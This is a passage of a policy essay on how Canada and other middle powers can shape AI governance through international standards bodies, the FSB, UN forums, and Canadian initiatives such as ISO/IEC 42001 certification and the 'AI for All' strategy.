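Others have drawn the analogy with finance since Fay did. In *Technoprudentialism* (2023), the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group compares the oversight of AI with the work of the FSB and the IMF, which it says operate "largely above normal politics and geopolitics". It also proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board alongside a UN scientific panel on AI. At Fay's institute, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) chose a treaty as their model in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*.

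Governments came closest to deciding on Fay's central idea at the UN in 2024. The secretary-general's advisory body on AI had proposed a new UN body to coordinate standards. The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact that September. According to Kerry and colleagues, the compact sidestepped the proposal and called on standards organisations to collaborate.

The politics have since become harder. Wasif (2026), in *Canada’s AI Future in a Whirlwind of Change*, writes that the United States has explicitly rejected centralised international authority over AI. It also hosted the G20 in 2026, and the G20 decides by consensus. Wasif expects overlapping and sometimes contradictory frameworks rather than a single regime.

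Other bodies now do parts of the work Fay had in mind for the DSB, but nobody has a mandate to divide the work among the standards bodies. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, although Wasif reports that American budget cuts have left the UN short of money. The UN also launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025. Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks already exists. The OECD's reporting system covers some of the monitoring, but only for one voluntary code. Government AI safety institutes test models. There has been less progress on platforms, where Fay started. Columbia Global's *Digital Platform Governance at a Crossroads* (2026) still finds fragmented oversight and under-resourced regulators, and calls for "stronger intermediary institutions".

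The FSB itself has taken on AI in finance. It consulted on a draft in June 2026 and by early November had issued 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*. Its reports to the G20 also covered stablecoins and modernising rulebooks, according to Wood (2026) in *Q&A*. An established body with a secretariat can evidently move fast on AI, which helps Fay's case.

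The FSB's limits also support his case. In August 2026 its chair, the Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 about frontier AI in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). The FSB was most worried about cyberattacks, and Bailey asked governments to prioritize supporting the safe release of new models. The FSB could only promise to look at what it might do "within its mandate and expertise". It can advise banks on how to use AI models, but its members are financial authorities, which don't supervise the companies that build the models.

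## What can Canada and other middle powers achieve through standards?

Fay's case for middle powers starts from the view that others already make digital rules for them. In his 2020 statement to the UN's trade and development body, Fay divides the online world into three "data realms":

- In the American realm, private companies lead. US trade agreements keep data moving freely across borders, and much of it ends up with American firms, which become more dominant as a result.
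- The European Union has no platforms of that size and relies on regulation, above all the GDPR.
- China keeps its citizens' data inside the country, where it can help to create national champions, and seeks more through its Belt and Road programme abroad.

By Fay's count, about 2 billion people live inside these realms, and close to 6 billion live outside them with little say over how the realms use their data. As examples, he cites the EU, which developed the GDPR without most of the countries that have to follow it, and China, which wants to become a leading standard-setter to embed its technology and spread its values.

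The GDPR spreads because companies want European customers. As an Observer Research Foundation article explains, a company that uses EU personal data must follow the GDPR or work under a framework that the EU accepts as equivalent. A middle power can do little about this, but it has an equal vote at ISO.

### India and Canada as leaders of the outsiders

In his December 2020 interview with Gateway House, Fay wanted India and Canada to bring the outsiders together. India was the world's largest democracy, had the largest digital identity programme and would soon lead the G20. Many developing countries were also looking for a champion. Canada was a democracy with a seat in the G7. Both countries had helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments formed in 2020, but this is a weak credential because the United States and the EU were founders too.

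Fay's hope rested partly on the roughly 6 billion people who live outside the EU, the United States and China, and his arithmetic is right. In their CIGI article *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, Stevenson and da Mota count 450 million Europeans, 330 million Americans and 1.4 billion Chinese. That makes about 2.2 billion of the some 7.8 billion people alive in 2020. But they draw a less hopeful conclusion from the figures. Companies obey the EU because they want to sell to its 450 million people, and nobody can set a condition for selling to the other 6 billion. Their governments would have to agree on one and then resist relaxing it for a company that promised to invest.

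Being left out of the existing realms doesn't give middle powers the same interests either. Canada accepted free data flows in its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, so it is already partly inside the American realm. India is big enough that it might prefer to become a fourth realm.

The number of countries on each side matters more at ISO, because countries vote there. In SC 42, the AI committee, 17 of the 49 participating members could block a draft if everyone voted, and the outsiders could probably find that many. But the EU's member states would have 27 votes if they all took part, so Europe could have the largest bloc there too. Writing a better draft is also much harder than blocking one, and Fay lists a lack of technical expertise among the outsiders' problems.

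India used its 2023 G20 presidency to promote digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems on which governments and companies can build services. The New Delhi leaders' declaration recognised a voluntary framework for it, according to Girard (2024), in *Toward a Model Code for Digital Safety*. India could draw on experience from its identity programme. The declaration was a success for an outsider, but it was not the joint campaign for global rules that Fay had suggested.

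Canada, Australia and India are setting up a technology partnership, according to the federal government's June 2026 AI strategy, "AI for All" (Government of Canada, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). The partnership covers AI, quantum computing, trade missions and introductions between companies, but standards are not among the listed areas.

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) has done more to help outsiders take part in standard-setting, though on a small scale. In February 2025 it ran a workshop in South Korea on getting small businesses into standards work, with 35 participants from 15 countries. That month it also signed a new workplan with Mongolia's standards agency, according to its report *Growth and prosperity through standardization* (2025). Future work may include training the people who run Mongolia's technical committees, particularly on digital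 subjects and AI. These efforts are much smaller than a bloc of 6 billion people, but they directly address the shortage of expertise.

### From data governance to AI

Fay appears to have made no public statement on the SCC's programmes or on Canada's AI bill and strategy. The detailed Canadian proposals from his institute are by Girard, who was the SCC's vice-president for strategy until 2018. That December, Girard (2018) wrote in *Canada Needs Standards to Support Big Data Analytics* that Canada had "virtually no institutional capacity" to develop standards for information and communication technology. He proposed a collaborative of interested organisations that would draw up a roadmap.

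The Standards Council of Canada convened a group on data governance standards in 2019, after the federal government named standards as a tool in its Digital Charter. More than 220 people from government, business, universities, civil society and Indigenous organisations took part. They worked through cases on health data, open banking and the food supply chain, and reduced hundreds of issues to 35 recommendations in the council's *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap* (2021). The roadmap follows the data value chain, as Fay does, and was meant partly to find areas where Canada could be a "standards setter" internationally.

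Another Canadian body was already publishing standards. In May 2020 the CIO Strategy Council, a non-profit in Ottawa, released a national standard on giving third parties access to data. Its director, Keith Jansa, said the council was developing such standards "to help inform public policy and future regulation" (Lowey, 2020, *New national standard for data governance published*). A year later, Fay and Medhora described the same sequence, in which the standard comes first and the law follows.

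The 2021 federal budget then gave the SCC C$8.6 million over five years for AI standards. The AI Governance Tracker's *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program* sets out the chronology. The money was part of the second phase of the national AI strategy, which totalled C$443 million, according to Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). Standards received about 2 per cent of that total, an average of C$1.7 million a year.

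In 2023 the SCC extended its data collaborative to AI. To guide the new group, it had commissioned a report from a University of Toronto institute. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Discerning signal from noise* (2023) argues that Canada has to influence international standards because its home market is so small. It recommends, among other things, that Canada:

- train and encourage more experts to draft proposals and serve as project editors or convenors at SC 42, where Canada had few academics and lacked consumer representatives;
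- pay for someone to speak for small companies that can't spare an employee for committee meetings;
- consider tax credits for research that leads to a proposal at a standards committee;
- give priority to ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, which ISO and the IEC have since published, in 2025, according to a list on Mondaq.

The institute also reports a First Nations objection that even if a standard limits the harm an AI system does in use, the system may have learned from data that a community never agreed to share. On this view, control over the data has to come before money for attending meetings. More committee seats would not resolve the objection, because it is a dispute about rights between governments, which a standards committee has no authority to settle.

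### A Canadian standard and its first certifier

Canada's biggest success came before most of this funding. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, began as a proposal from the Canadian mirror committee, the group of Canadian experts who follow SC 42 and prepare the country's position. SC 42 approved the groundwork a year before the budget and assigned the drafting to a working group that now has a Canadian convener.

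According to the SCC's annual report, ISO and the IEC approved two more Canadian-led projects in 2024–25: a guide explaining what ISO/IEC 42001 requires and why, and an international standard on how to implement it. The SCC also counts 244 Canadians in leadership roles on ISO and IEC committees, but that figure covers every field, not just AI.

The SCC tried to turn the standard into a working certification scheme before ISO had finished the text. According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information site, a pilot began in 2022 with Ernst & Young's Canadian firm as the trial assessor and ATB Financial, an Alberta financial institution, as the first participant. The pilot used the draft standard to assess how an organisation managed its AI, and separately reviewed AI products and services.

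In 2025 MHM Advisory became the first firm the SCC accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The SCC used a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for such certifiers, instead of waiting for the final version, and later moved the firm to it. Sartoretto (2025) reports in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* that the SCC's vice-president for accreditation said the pilot had provided enough evidence to do so. This gave Canadian companies an accredited certifier early, and gave the SCC some practical experience to share with other countries. MHM Advisory is still the only accredited firm, though Sartoretto writes that more have applied.

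The SCC also learned from the pilot that Canada's own standard has a limit. ISO/IEC 42001 is intentionally general, and Sartoretto recommends that in riskier settings it be paired with sector-specific schemes whose criteria an auditor can test, as the food industry does. This generality probably helped dozens of countries agree on the standard, but it also means that the standard carries few distinctively Canadian values abroad, since companies with very different ideas about privacy or surveillance could set up the same committees and keep the same records.

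A domestic standard may be a better way for Canada to promote its values than an international one. In 2025 Canada published what the government calls the world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI, meant to find barriers before they affect users. Canadians could write it without persuading China or the United States, but nobody abroad has to use it.

### After the death of the AI bill

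In its report on the pilot, the Standards Council of Canada (2024) still described the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as forthcoming. Ministers had introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. AIDA would have imposed stricter duties on those who develop or deploy "high-impact" AI and left much of the detail to regulations. According to its preamble, AI that crosses borders should be consistent with national and international standards, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute found it unclear whether the regulations would rely on those standards.

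AIDA died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Canada has no general AI statute. Schaan told senators in February 2026 that AI was already governed by privacy law and by the rules of the financial, transport and health regulators. A legal analysis on Mondaq of the June strategy concludes that the government is not planning comprehensive AI legislation for now and is unlikely to revive AIDA. Ministers have since introduced a privacy bill, C-36, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*.

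Canada's work on standards has therefore continued without the law it might have supported. Under its "AI for All" strategy, the government will renew the SCC's five-year AI funding, which had run out, so that Canada can "shape global AI standards" and develop testing and certification. The strategy gives no figure for this funding, though it lists C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government also plans a Canada Trusted AI Certification to help people recognise trustworthy products.

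That second promise is one sentence long and does not specify a standard. The choice matters because ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how an organisation works, while a shopper who sees a "trusted AI" mark will assume that somebody has tested the product. The product reviews in the SCC's pilot would be a more suitable starting point. Coutinho and Potts (2026), in *Building Trust through Governance*, want the programme to require UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, which would make developers identify the people a system affects and engage with them. This would make the mark more meaningful, but it would also create more work for small companies.

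The government could also create demand for certification through its own purchasing. In its strategy, the government says it wants to be an "anchor customer" for Canadian technology firms, but it doesn't connect this goal to standards. If it required certification in its tenders, it could make a voluntary standard matter without passing a law. It would have to help small firms with the cost, or the requirement would favour the large suppliers it wants to rely on less.

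### Girard's plans for getting standards used

Girard's later proposals also address how to give standards force without waiting for Parliament. In *Enhancing Compliance with Privacy Legislation through Standardization*, Girard (2023) proposes that Canada's privacy commissioners form an advisory body. The commissioners would decide together which standards they need, review the drafts and oversee certification programmes. Each could then accept or reject the result, so none would give up independence. Regulators of electrical safety, plumbing and gas already work in a similar way. In 2020, Canadian regulations contained 6,073 references to standards and safety codes.

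Girard has a good precedent in the Canadian Standards Association's model privacy code. In the 1990s the federal and Ontario privacy offices joined companies and consumers on a committee of the association. It published a code of ten principles in March 1996, and Parliament later wrote the code into the federal privacy law of 2000. This history is better evidence for Fay's claim that standards become law than anything he cites. But the code came from one country's committee, which included regulators, and the same route would be much harder at ISO.

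Girard's 2024 proposal is more ambitious. It calls for a model code for digital safety that would cover AI, platforms and digital services and work like Canada's building codes. Those codes state what a building must achieve, such as letting people escape a fire, and list the technical standards that count as achieving it. A Canadian task force would choose existing standards for the digital code, ask standards bodies to write any that were missing, and offer the code to like-minded countries. The Digital Governance Council, a Canadian membership organisation, began exploring the idea in 2024.

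The task force would do some of what Fay wanted from the Digital Stability Board, but with a coalition of volunteers instead of the G20. Girard chose this route because governments do not agree on creating a global body. The drawback is weak enforcement. A builder who ignores the building code may not get a permit, whereas a platform that ignored Girard's voluntary code would at worst lose a certificate and perhaps some contracts. Girard argues that codes can have an effect even when no regulator adopts them. That seems plausible for a company selling software to hospitals, but much less plausible for a social network whose users have never heard of the code.

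### What a committee seat is worth

Middle powers can get subjects onto SC 42's agenda. Canada proposed ISO/IEC 42001, Germany proposed the companion standard for certifiers, and Singapore proposed the one on testing generative AI. Germany belongs to the EU realm, but Singapore, like Canada, is an outsider. Whoever makes the proposal also has a chance to frame the discussion. Girard explains that Canadian committees often begin with a "seed document" from one participant, which the others then edit instead of starting from their own text.

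It's harder to say how much difference Canada made. ISO already had management standards for quality and information security, so another country might well have proposed one for AI a year or two later. Canada plausibly influenced the timing and the first draft, but there is no proof that it changed what companies do.

Europe has also shown that a realm can write its own standard when a middle power's already exists. In 2023 the Schwartz Reisman Institute predicted that European standards for the AI Act would probably not differ much from ISO's. It reasoned that, under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, Europe's standards bodies should write new standards only where no international one exists. But those bodies wrote EN 18286 even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. A Canadian company that sells a hiring tool in Europe and elsewhere may now have to work with both. The institute had warned that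 this kind of split would hurt countries with small home markets most.

Canadian companies are badly placed to bear the cost of helping to set standards. Stevenson and da Mota report that more than 98 per cent of the country's technology firms are small or micro-sized, and 85 per cent have fewer than ten employees. The head of Canvass AI, an industrial AI company in Toronto, told a World Trade Organization committee that complying with several countries' rules was one of its highest costs. Few firms of this size can send an engineer to committee meetings for three years, as multinationals can. Some standards organisations also give more votes to members who pay higher fees. Canada's seats may therefore go to employees of foreign companies, whose interests may differ from Canada's.

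Stevenson and da Mota want Canada to write its own rules where it has particular needs, such as online harms, Indigenous data rights and banking. Elsewhere, they think it should connect other countries' rules instead of adding a comprehensive regime of its own. Their most useful proposal is mutual recognition, in which an assessment in one market counts in another. Outside AI, testing laboratories have been able since December 2024 to obtain accreditation from both the SCC and an American body, A2LA, through a single assessment. If the SCC could arrange something similar with European assessors for high-risk AI, it would probably save a ten-person company more than another convenor's post would. There is some time to negotiate, since the EU's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, but a bilateral arrangement would need the EU's agreement.

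Germany has become Canada's main partner. In February 2026 the two countries launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which is meant to share computing infrastructure and research and to set common standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI. The Canadian government also reports working with the United Kingdom on AI standards. Canada is therefore moving closer to one of the realms Fay describes, which may be more realistic than leading the 6 billion people outside them, but does little for the developing countries whose lack of a voice he complained about.

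Marijan, a CIGI senior fellow, thinks the alliance is the strategy's most promising geopolitical idea but that the government hasn't worked it out. In *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, she asks the government to name the international forums it intends to lead and to explain what it means by "Canadian values". The phrase comes from Mark Carney, who said in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) that AI should be "governed by Canadian values". Without an explanation, Canadian delegates to SC 42 can defend good engineering and Canadian companies' market access, but they can't know which compromises on privacy or fairness go too far.

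Canada's dependence on American technology limits what it can achieve through standards, and no standards committee can change that. The government admits in its strategy that Canadian organisations rely on foreign computing providers and that nearly all AI chips are manufactured abroad. In the Senate, Katherine Hay, a former head of the charity Kids Help Phone, asked what would happen if an American executive order demanded the charity's data from an Amazon data centre in Montreal. Schaan described two possible defences. A Canadian operator could take control of the cloud service, or the provider and the customer could each hold an encryption key, so that neither could read the data alone.

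Standards could help with both. A committee could specify how to hand over the controls and manage the keys, and auditors could check that a provider had complied. Portability standards, which are on Fay and Medhora's list, would make it easier for a customer to leave. But the provider would still be subject to American law, and the customer would need an alternative to move to.
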